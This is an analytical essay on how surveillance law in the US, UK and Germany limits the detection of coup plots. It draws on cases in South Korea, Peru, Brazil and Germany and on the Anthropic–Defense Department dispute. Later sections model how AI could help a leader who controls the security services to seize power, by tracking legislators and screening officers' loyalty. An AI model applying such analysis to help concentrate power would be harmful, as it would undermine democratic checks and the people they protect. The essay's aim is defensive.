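Democracies restrict what their security services may collect, and the restrictions depend heavily on who the suspect is. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, soldiers and officials with access to secrets have less privacy than other citizens, while elected politicians often have more. A coup plot could include people from all these groups.

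### Citizens suspected of a domestic plot

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause, roughly good factual grounds to expect evidence of a crime. In 1972 the Supreme Court considered a case in which the government had recorded the calls of a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. No judge had approved the wiretap, but the attorney general said it protected the nation from domestic subversion. The Court ruled that the government needs a judge's approval even for that purpose.

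American investigators normally need a criminal wiretap order to listen to a plotter's calls. A judge must find probable cause that someone is committing a crime on a fixed list, which includes treason and sedition, and must also find that ordinary investigative methods have failed or would probably fail.

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government must instead show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the Justice Department. An American target must also be engaged in espionage, terrorism or sabotage for a foreign power, according to a House Intelligence Committee summary. A senior national security official certifies the application, the attorney general or one of two other Justice Department officials approves it, and a judge on a special court decides whether to grant it. The law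 does not cover a colonel who plots without foreign help.

Metadata is easier to get. The special court can order its collection without finding probable cause, but if the information concerns an American, the purpose must be counterterrorism or counterintelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*.

Americans can also come under surveillance through the foreigners they talk to. Section 702 of FISA lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's communications without a warrant, so it might find a plotter who had emailed a foreign official under surveillance. The FBI made 119,383 such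 searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, for the first time since it passed the law in 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Collection continues because the FISA court had already approved it until March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to revive the law through the annual defense bill before a new Congress takes office. More than 25 civil society groups oppose this effort and want to require warrants for searches about Americans. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill.

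British and German intelligence services can intercept a person's communications even if that person has no foreign link. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an interception warrant if it is necessary and proportionate for national security or against serious crime, and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge, must approve it. Germany's domestic intelligence service can intercept calls if facts suggest that someone is planning or committing a listed offence, such as high treason, which includes overthrowing the constitutional order by force. The interior ministry orders the interception, and the independent G 10 Commission must approve it.

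| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test for tapping a domestic plotter's phone | Probable cause of a listed crime | Necessary and proportionate for national security or against serious crime | Facts suggesting a listed offence |
| Who decides | A judge | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Interior ministry and G 10 Commission for intelligence; normally a judge for police |
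| Extra powers over soldiers | Inspections, monitored military systems, continuous vetting | Vetting, monitored military systems | Vetting and a dedicated intelligence service |
| Extra protection for national legislators | Limited, mainly for legislative work | Prime minister must also approve interception | Strict test for any observation by domestic intelligence |

People's chances of challenging suspected surveillance vary widely between countries. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), civilians sued over the US Army's collection of information on political protest, which they said discouraged people from speaking freely. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the mere existence of the programme had not caused them specific harm. Someone who cannot prove that he was watched therefore struggles to get a hearing in the United States. In Britain, a special tribunal can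 hear complaints without such proof. German services must tell the targets of interception afterwards, once doing so no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance.

### Soldiers and people with security clearances

American commanders can inspect barracks without suspecting anyone, provided that the main purpose is to keep the unit fit for duty and not to gather evidence for a trial. With probable cause, a commander can authorise a search that would require a judge's warrant in civilian life. Military computers display a notice that users have no privacy on them and that the government may monitor, intercept and search what they do, so an officer who plotted a coup by military email would have little legal protection.

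The Defense Department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities lets its intelligence units deliberately collect information on Americans only if the information is needed for an authorised mission and fits a listed category. These categories include personnel security, which covers soldiers and staff, and counterintelligence. But the government defines counterintelligence as work against threats connected with foreign powers or terrorists, so a coup that officers planned on their own would mainly be a case for the FBI or military criminal investigators. An older directive limits what the department may collect on civilians unconnected with it, but makes an exception for people who actively encourage soldiers to disobey orders or break the law.

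People who apply for a security clearance sign a form that lets investigators check their police, credit, employment and other records. The form also asks whether they have ever belonged to an organisation dedicated to overthrowing the government by force. Officials used to repeat these checks every five or ten years. Under continuous vetting, automated systems now look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs for as long as a person holds a clearance. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, by late 2021.

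This consent is broad, but it doesn't let investigators listen to an officer's private calls or read messages on his own phone. Vetting would detect a sudden debt more easily than a conspiracy, and a check that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would produce 3,600 false alarms. However, officials can withdraw a clearance on much weaker evidence than a criminal court would need, so they could remove a suspected plotter from a sensitive post without proof, even if the officer was innocent.

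In Germany, a separate military counterintelligence service, the MAD, watches the armed forces. It looks for spies and for people who oppose the democratic constitution, and it can use informers and covert observation. It also vets recruits before they receive weapons training. Its authority is largely limited to the defence ministry's own personnel. The domestic intelligence service normally handles civilian plotters and retired officers, so the two services have to share information when a plot also involves current personnel.

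Soldiers can also be punished for not reporting a plot. Under American military law, a soldier who knows of a mutiny or sedition commits a crime if he does not take all reasonable steps to inform his superiors. German criminal law punishes anyone, civilian or soldier, who receives credible information about planned high treason in time to prevent it and fails to report it. An officer apparently reported the alleged Nigerian plot out of fear of a similar law.

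### Elected politicians

In 1966 the British prime minister Harold Wilson promised that the authorities would not tap MPs' phones, but a tribunal ruled in 2015 that this promise had no legal force. Under section 26 of the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister now needs approval from both the prime minister and a judicial commissioner before issuing a warrant to intercept a legislator's communications. A similar rule applies to hacking a legislator's devices. Since 2024 the prime minister has been able to name up to five ministers who can approve urgent warrants if the prime minister is incapacitated or cannot communicate securely.

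The protection has two weaknesses. It covers content but not metadata, so an agency can learn whom an MP phones without the prime minister's approval. It also depends on the prime minister, who is normally a member of parliament too. Taken literally, section 26 means that an agency investigating a prime minister for planning a self-coup would need his approval to intercept his own calls.

In Germany, the protection of members of parliament from surveillance rests on a case about Bodo Ramelow, a politician from the Left party. The domestic intelligence service had kept a file on him for years, using publicly available information, because it suspected parts of his party of opposing the constitution, though it did not accuse him personally of doing so. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled this surveillance unlawful. Watching a member of parliament interferes with his freedom to represent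 voters, who may avoid him if they think he is being watched. The court allowed it only in exceptional cases, for instance if a member uses his seat to fight the democratic order or fights it actively and aggressively by other means.

The ruling matters for AI because the court treated the systematic collection of public information about a legislator as an intrusion, even though the service had not tapped Ramelow's phone or sent informers. Software that compiled every speech, interview and social media post by every member of parliament would raise the same objection on a much larger scale.

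The US Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned outside Congress about their speeches and debates, but it contains no general ban on watching them. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for information about elected officials. In other investigations, prosecutors can often get legislators' phone records with a subpoena. In 2023, while investigating the attempt to overturn the 2020 election, they obtained several Republican senators' records for 4–7 January 2021. Prosecutors wanted to know who had contacted the senators around the day a crowd stormed the Capitol, but the senators believed the administration was spying on its opponents. Both concerns are reasonable, and a ban on such requests would protect guilty legislators as well as innocent ones.

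### Purchased data and searches by AI

American law concentrates on how the government obtains information. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Phone apps collect much the same information, and brokers resell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data and did not believe the ruling required a warrant for purchases. It said its staff had searched the American part of the data five times in two and a half years.

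A service could use such data, even without names, to see which phones left an army base together and where they spent the night. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

AI makes the legal gap around purchased data more important, because a shortage of analysts no longer limits how much of that data an agency can examine. Rules that require approval to search for information about a named American are also hard to apply, because an official could tell an AI model to report anyone who seemed disloyal without naming a person. It is unclear whether that would count as one search, a million or none. In a brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, and the Center for Democracy & Technology argue that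 existing law does not protect people from the use of AI tools on purchased data.

Britain and Germany regulate what agencies do with data after they obtain it. British intelligence agencies need a warrant to keep and examine bulk datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them, even if they bought the data, although a lighter procedure introduced in 2024 covers data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 2023, ruling in a case about police software in Hesse and Hamburg that combining records the police already hold lawfully is a new intrusion, because the analysis can reveal things that no single record shows. The more data the software covers and the more freely it can search for patterns, the stronger the grounds the police need. They could justify a broad analysis by pointing to a concrete threat to the security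 of the state, but not by a general wish to know which officers are unhappy.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a 2025 contract dispute over what American law allows. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways not foreseen when existing laws were written.

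According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Anthropic and the department may mean different things by the term. If all such surveillance were illegal, Anthropic's restriction would have barred nothing that the law allowed. But agencies can lawfully buy records on millions of Americans, and a promise to obey the law does not rule out analysing them.

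On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results so far:

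- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not that kind of risk.

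Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan in September. Both cases concern how the government treated Anthropic, so neither is likely to settle which kinds of AI surveillance are legal.

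Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its products. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But a supplier that refuses to help can slow down officials who want to use surveillance against political rivals, if other suppliers refuse too.

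Anthropic's restriction was a weak safeguard in any case. According to Lin's order, the company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The government version of the model recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see them. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only if someone in the government told the company.

### How Germany uncovered the Reichsbürger plot

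Reichsbürger ("citizens of the Reich") deny that the Federal Republic of Germany is a legitimate state. On 7 December 2022, about 3,000 police officers searched more than 130 properties and arrested 25 people, most of them accused of belonging to a group that wanted to overthrow the state. According to prosecutors, the group planned to storm parliament with armed men and install a minor aristocrat, Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuß, as head of a new government. Its alleged members include a former paratroop commander, former special-forces soldiers and Birgit Malsack-Winkemann, a judge who had sat in parliament for the far-right AfD until 2021.

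The authorities used powers that require a specific suspicion:

1. The domestic intelligence service had watched the wider movement since 2016, because it rejects the constitutional order.
2. Investigators are thought to have come across the group in April 2022, when they exposed another circle's plan to kidnap the health minister.
3. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, which let them ask judges for permission to tap suspects' phones. Police also followed suspects.
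4. A judge at the Federal Court of Justice issued the arrest warrants.

Membership of the Reichsbürger movement would have been almost useless for identifying the plotters. The domestic intelligence service counted about 23,000 members in 2022, and prosecutors have put 26 people on trial, or about one for every 900 members. Investigators made progress by following links from people they already suspected. The group also made itself easy to find by trying to recruit soldiers and police officers, and by asking people to sign confidentiality agreements, which created written evidence of the secret.

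Malsack-Winkemann's case shows how legal protections for politicians can also shield suspected plotters. Prosecutors allege that she led other plotters through parliament's buildings in August 2021, while she was still a member. Under the Ramelow ruling, the domestic intelligence service would have needed strong individual grounds to observe her at that time. In 2022 Berlin's justice department tried to remove her as a judge because of her political statements. A court refused that October, in part because the constitution protects what members say in parliament. Police arrested her less than two months later.

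The refusal was not necessarily a mistake, because the court had to judge her statements, not a plot that police were still investigating in secret. If governments could remove judges for speeches in parliament, they could also remove judges who had only criticised them.

Courts in Stuttgart, Munich and Frankfurt have been trying the 26 defendants since spring 2024. The trials were still under way in August 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Der Reichsbürger-Prozess* (2026), and the charges remain unproven against any defendant without a final verdict. Tornau (2026), in *Reichsbürger-Prozess in Frankfurt*, reports that a former special-forces soldier incriminated himself while blaming others, including a clairvoyant, for the coup plans. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Reichsbürger vor Gericht* describes the length of the proceedings as a challenge for the justice system. Careful trials take years,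 but they test the kind of evidence that Turkish courts accepted too readily.

### Who benefits from the limits

A more disciplined group might have escaped detection. Laws that require suspicion before surveillance are least useful against a few serving officers who trust one another, use their own phones and have no foreign contacts. AI could make such a group even harder to detect by letting it manage without the kind of recruits who gave investigators their leads. A security service could try to find the group by analysing every officer's private messages, but even if the law allowed this, false alarms would be a problem.

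The same limits protect people who want to replace the government by winning an election. Ramelow became head of Thuringia's state government in 2014, a year after the Constitutional Court ruled in his favour. The service that kept the file on him reported to federal interior ministers from rival parties. With current AI, it could have assembled a far more detailed file in an afternoon, and similar files on every other opposition politician.

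A democracy can get better at detecting plots among soldiers without giving ministers more power over politicians. It can require soldiers to report plots, protect those who do, and vet officers who command units near the capital more thoroughly. It can also let judges approve wider surveillance once there is evidence against particular people. If ministers lead the plot, who receives the warning matters more than how much surveillance there is. American intelligence agencies have inspectors general who can take urgent complaints to Congress, but the president can dismiss many of them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government, including the Defense Department's.

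## Coups by people who control the security services

So far the security services have mostly been the plotters' opponents. But a head of government can plot to seize extra power, and so can the head of a security service. The people who would normally discover the plot then work for the plotter. The argument that such plots are especially hard to detect has four premises:

1. The plotter commands the watchers, so they may not investigate him, and warnings from below go to him or his allies.
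2. Surveillance shows him who is likely to resist, and he can transfer, dismiss or arrest those people first.
3. He can disguise preparations as lawful business, such as appointments, military operations and emergency planning.
4. Few people need to know the full plan, because officials and soldiers routinely carry out orders without hearing the reasons.

If all four hold, the plot will probably stay secret until it begins, and better surveillance will help the plotter.

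The first premise has a large effect on the result of the exposure formula. Suppose twenty people know the plan and each has a 3% chance of giving it away. If every leak reaches somebody independent of the plotter, the chance of exposure is 46%. If only one leak in three does, the chance falls to 18%, or to 5% if only five people know the plan.

Leaders who break the rules to keep power usually succeed. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counted 110 attempts by leaders between 1945 and 2024 to stay in office beyond their terms. Of these, 87 succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. But overstaying a term differs from seizing extra power in the middle of one, and a high success rate does not show that nobody saw the attempts coming.

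### South Korea in 1979

In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. Major General Chun Doo-hwan led the Defense Security Command, the military counterintelligence service, and took charge of the investigation. This gave him authority over the police, the prosecutors and the discredited intelligence agency. On 12 December his men arrested the army chief of staff, General Jeong Seung-hwa, supposedly for involvement in the assassination. President Choi Kyu-hah approved the arrest only the next morning, after Chun's side had won.

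The premises fit Chun's coup well, although it was not a self-coup, because he was not the incumbent. A murder inquiry gave him an official reason to send armed men to the army chief's house. Most of the officers who knew of the plan belonged to Hanahoe, a secret society whose members had helped one another's careers for years.

Surveillance mattered most on the night of the coup. The command monitored the army's telephone lines, so Chun's officers could hear loyal commanders calling for troops. The officers then telephoned friends in the units being summoned and persuaded them to stay put or turn back. The heads of the capital garrison and the special forces refused to give in, but their subordinates arrested them.

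The command had also recorded the calls, and a magazine published some of the recordings in 1995. A court convicted Chun of mutiny and treason in 1996. The Supreme Court upheld his life sentence in 1997, more than 17 years after the coup, and the president pardoned him eight months later.

### Peru in 1992

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990 without a majority in Congress. His adviser Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army captain, ran the National Intelligence Service without officially heading it, and used its information about officers to influence promotions. In late 1991 a decree let the president choose the commanders of the armed forces and keep them past the normal retirement date. Fujimori put General Nicolás Hermoza, an ally of Montesinos, in command of the army. The president was visibly promoting his friends, as many presidents do.

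On the evening of 5 April 1992, Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Most ministers had learned of this only shortly before, and the prime minister resigned. Soldiers surrounded Congress and confined leading politicians to their homes. Army intelligence agents seized the journalist Gustavo Gorriti, who had investigated Montesinos, and took his computer.

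Members of Congress met in private and swore in the vice-president, Máximo San Román, as president, but the army ignored him. Polls showed that most Peruvians supported Fujimori. That November, General Jaime Salinas Sedó and other officers planned to restore the constitution, but the government found out and arrested them, so detecting a coup plot protected a ruler who had broken the constitution himself.

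Montesinos secretly filmed himself bribing politicians, judges and media owners. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast one of the tapes, and Fujimori's government collapsed within ten weeks. The tapes showed later bribes, not the self-coup. In 2009 a court sentenced Fujimori to 25 years in prison for two massacres and two kidnappings, including Gorriti's, but he never stood trial for dissolving Congress.

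### Brazil in 2022 and 2023

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 but remained in office until the end of the year. According to prosecutors, he and his allies prepared a decree to overturn the result. General Mario Fernandes, an official in the presidency, wrote a plan to kill the president-elect, his running mate and the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes. Fernandes later admitted writing it but said it was only a private thought he had typed up.

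In December Bolsonaro discussed the decree with the heads of the armed forces. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to support it, while the navy's commander allegedly offered his troops. The two refusals probably stopped the plan, but neither commander made it public. On 8 January 2023, a week after his successor took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

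Police learned much of the story only after May 2023, when they seized the phone of Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid in an inquiry into forged vaccination records. Cid agreed to cooperate.

A separate investigation found that people in the civilian intelligence agency, Abin, had used the program FirstMile to locate the phones of judges, politicians and journalists without court approval. Abin stopped using it in 2021, and its director, Alexandre Ramagem, left in early 2022, so FirstMile did not help with the plan that December. Police say the plotters followed Moraes by other means, including an aide who collected information about his movements. The case is good evidence that a leader's allies can misuse an intelligence agency, but weaker evidence that the agency's surveillance helped the plot.

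In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. Ramagem received 16 years.

### South Korea in 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. The Defense Counterintelligence Command, which Chun had once led under an earlier name, sent personnel to the commission and supported plans to detain politicians (Bahk, 2026, *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command*).

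A court found that the service's commander, Yeo In-hyung, had met Yoon and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, several times beforehand to discuss how to carry out the plan. Choi (2026), in the Korean-language *Martial Law Commanders All Sentenced to Prison*, describes a memo in which Yeo listed the arrest of 14 prominent people, the use of detention sites and the seizure of the election commission's servers, and events that night largely matched the memo.

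Other officials knew much less. The court found too little evidence that the army chief of staff, whom Yoon appointed martial law commander that day, had helped plan it. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before his broadcast, and several testified that he only informed them of his decision. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he told nine others too late or not at all.

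Yoon could also prepare under cover of his normal duties. An appeals court found that he had approved drone flights over North Korea to provoke a response he could use as a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Soldiers who launched the drones could have mistaken the flights for an ordinary secret operation.

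Surveillance's contribution is less clear. Between March and September 2024, Yeo's command compiled files on generals. Investigators suspect he wanted to fill senior posts with officers who would support martial law. Yeo says a previous defence minister ordered the files for other reasons, according to Lee Chang-hoon's Korean-language *Yeo Says Personnel Files Were Not Preparation for Martial Law* (2026).

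On the night itself, the arrest teams did not know where to find their targets. Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the civilian National Intelligence Service, later testified that Yeo had read him a list of names and asked for help finding them, which Hong did not provide.

Many soldiers were reluctant too. The head of the Capital Defense Command passed on an order from Yoon to remove legislators from the chamber. Choi reports that, according to the court, the Command's troops used no direct violence partly because field commanders and soldiers were passive and citizens resisted. Legislators got past the troops and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

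Yeo's notes became important evidence, but one of them is ambiguous. About a month before martial law, he wrote a memo on his phone about the "common opinion" of four people, each identified by a single Korean letter. Prosecutors say the four had agreed to take part. Yeo says they all opposed martial law, and he disputes the prosecutors' reading of one letter, according to Kim Da-un's Korean-language *Yeo Says All the Commanders Opposed Martial Law* (2026). Software that searched officers' phones could have found this memo before martial law was declared, but it could not have established what the memo meant.

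South Korean courts have dealt with the affair in separate trials, and several cases are not yet final:

- In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His appeal is under way.
- In June the former defence minister received three years for giving military secrets to a civilian to help set up a team to investigate alleged election fraud, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role*. The former head of military intelligence received two years for giving a list of agents to a retired commander, as reported in Jang's Korean-language *Former Commander Moon Sang-ho Gets Two Years* (2026).
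- In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying and destroying the official proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest. That verdict is final.
- In August an appeals court raised the sentence of Cho Tae-yong, the former director of the National Intelligence Service, to two and a half years, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court increases ex-spy chief's sentence to 2 1/2 years* (2026).
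- In September five former commanders received between nine and 18 years, with the longest term for Yeo, as reported in The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).
- In October a court acquitted two former generals accused of involvement in planning martial law at a fast-food restaurant hours before the declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026).
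- On 4 December an appeals court reduced Yoon's sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23. The former defence minister also received 23 years, and Yeo received ten.

### Publicity, refusal and records

A self-coup planned in secret becomes public when the leader announces it. In Seoul, legislators then had about two and a half hours to reach the chamber and vote. In Lima, the army obeyed the president and most of the public approved, so the announcement did little to stop him. Publicity helps stop a self-coup only if an institution can still act and enough soldiers hesitate to stop that institution.

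AI could reduce the time opponents have to stop a coup. Ending martial law required the votes of 151 of the National Assembly's 300 members, and 190 voted to end it. Keeping 40 of those 190 out would have blocked the vote. A service that could locate every legislator's phone might have managed this without Hong's help. Locating phones does not require AI, as FirstMile shows, but AI could plan dozens of arrests at once and redirect the teams as people moved.

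The second check is that commanders may refuse, which works partly because the leader doesn't know who will. Bolsonaro had appointed both of the commanders who turned him down. Suppose a leader needs three commanders, and each one he picks as loyal has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all three obey is 51%. If AI analysis of officers' messages and careers raised each commander's chance of obeying to 95%, the chance that all three obey would be 86%.

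Nobody has shown that AI can predict how an officer will behave in a constitutional crisis, and officers who expect surveillance will hide their opinions. But false positives matter less here than in a search for plotters, because a leader who wrongly doubts a loyal general can promote someone else without explaining why.

A coup leader who controls the security services would still need people to run the country afterwards. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through society. AI that could replace officials as well as soldiers would weaken this check on the leader's power, both during the coup and for years after it.

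Records, the third check, usually help only after the plotter has lost power. Chun was president for more than seven years before a court heard the case against him. A leader who expects to win may therefore not fear the records he leaves. AI could strengthen this check if plotters used it to draft decrees and lists, because they would leave more records. But a leader who controlled the AI system could delete those records and might dismiss any that survived as fakes.

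AI probably threatens refusal more than any other check. Refusal stopped or slowed the plans in Brazil and South Korea before they could succeed, whereas records mainly helped to punish people afterwards.

### Dividing the services

South Korea has responded by dissolving the Defense Counterintelligence Command. The service had changed its name after earlier scandals but kept almost all its powers, according to The Financial News' Korean-language *Counterintelligence Command Dissolved After 49 Years* (2026). Three organisations replaced it this summer, according to Bahk's *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (2026). One handles counterintelligence, another inspects military security, and the third investigates espionage and leaks.

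The division addresses one problem from 1979, when Chun controlled both surveillance and the main criminal investigation. The counterintelligence service no longer has authority over joint investigations during martial law. But all three organisations belong to the defence ministry, and the defence minister, who was one of the plotters in 2024, could have given orders to three services almost as easily as to one.

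Dividing the services between ministers, or between the government and an independent body, would make such a coup harder, but it would also bring back the problem of rival agencies withholding information from one another. South Korea's National Intelligence Service was already separate from the military in 2024, so Yeo had to ask Hong for help and Hong could refuse. If both services had fed their data into a shared AI system, Yeo might not have needed to ask.

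The government made these changes by presidential decree, so a later president might be able to reverse them by decree. It also plans a law, which would be harder to undo, that would define what counterintelligence personnel may do and set penalties for abuses.

### Reporting outside the executive

The reform adds an inspector from outside the service, a committee of civilian experts and regular reports to the National Assembly. According to The Financial News, the committee works directly under the defence minister, so it would be a weak check on him. The reports are more independent, but they cover the basic guidelines for counterintelligence work. The Assembly might learn from them that a service was slowly expanding its powers, but not that its commander was planning arrests for the following week.

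Officials need a quicker way to send urgent warnings. Hong testified that he told his director, Cho, about the planned arrests that night, and prosecutors accused Cho of failing to inform the National Assembly. If officials in Hong's position had legal protection to go straight to the speaker or a designated judge, a director's silence would matter less. They should also be able to warn more than one institution, because a coup can target several at once, as when Fujimori moved against Congress and the courts on the same night.

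The two Brazilian commanders had a similar choice. Their refusal denied Bolsonaro their troops but left him free to look for other officers. If they had been required to report such a proposal outside the executive, the plan could have been exposed weeks before the January riot. But a commander might reasonably fear that a public accusation would start the confrontation he wanted to avoid.

### Logs that the government cannot erase

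A surveillance system can record who ran each search, whom they searched for and under what authority. Such records let Brazilian investigators identify people Abin had tracked, but only after the tracking had ended. If the system had immediately sent a copy of each entry to a court or a parliamentary auditor, an independent official could have asked much earlier why Abin was locating judges.

Keeping copies of the records elsewhere also makes it pointless to delete the originals. Yoon destroyed the false version of his martial law proclamation, and prosecutors had to establish what had happened from other evidence. Lodging only hashes with a court would not be enough, because the court could not use them to recover what a deleted entry had contained.

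AI could help auditors by reading millions of log entries and picking out searches for legislators, judges or journalists that had no case number. Mistakes would be much less harmful than in a hunt for plotters, because the auditors would first ask an official to justify the search, not arrest anybody. However, the log would not include surveillance that officials carried out with private equipment, and secret services would object to sharing the names of genuine spies. The auditors could start with coded names and ask a judge to reveal one when they had grounds for suspicion.

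### Protecting people who refuse

People who refuse orders usually have to decide quickly, without knowing who will win. Yoon's government dismissed Hong within days. The soldiers who moved slowly in Seoul were safe largely because martial law failed, and some still went through investigations and trials.

South Korean law rewards people who cooperate after the crime. The court found that the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, had played the leading part in sending his troops to the National Assembly. But he cooperated from an early stage, so the law required the court to reduce his sentence. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years, and he received nine. This may encourage confessions, but it doesn't reward an officer who prevents the crime by refusing to deploy.

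A better law would protect an officer's rank, pay and pension while an independent court decided whether the order he had refused was unlawful, which it could do within days. This would make refusal less risky while the coup's outcome was uncertain, though it would not protect him if the coup succeeded and the new ruler controlled the court. It would also matter less if AI let leaders replace officers likely to refuse orders in advance, so the law should allow challenges to sudden transfers and dismissals of senior commanders.

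### Giving up some surveillance

The South Korean government has also promised to stop the military from monitoring its members' general conduct and collecting gossip about their reputations. A future commander like Yeo would then have less information about who might resist, but an honest service could also have less information about a colonel plotting a coup, though the new headquarters still looks for foreign spies and terrorists. Critics quoted in Metro Seoul's Korean-language *Fears of a Security Gap Spread* (2026) warn that the reform will weaken counterintelligence, and some see it as another political attack on the service after a change of government.

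In October 2026, Seoul Shinmun's Korean-language *Counterintelligence Agents' Dilemma over Gathering Reputations* reported that the new organisations still had a role in collecting opinions about people for background checks. The rules are vague, so agents fear being accused of illegal spying if they do this and of neglecting their duty if they don't. The authorities also still hold the old service's files on 590,000 former service members. Human analysts could use only a small part of these files, but a future president could have a language model search them all for retired officers likely to support him.
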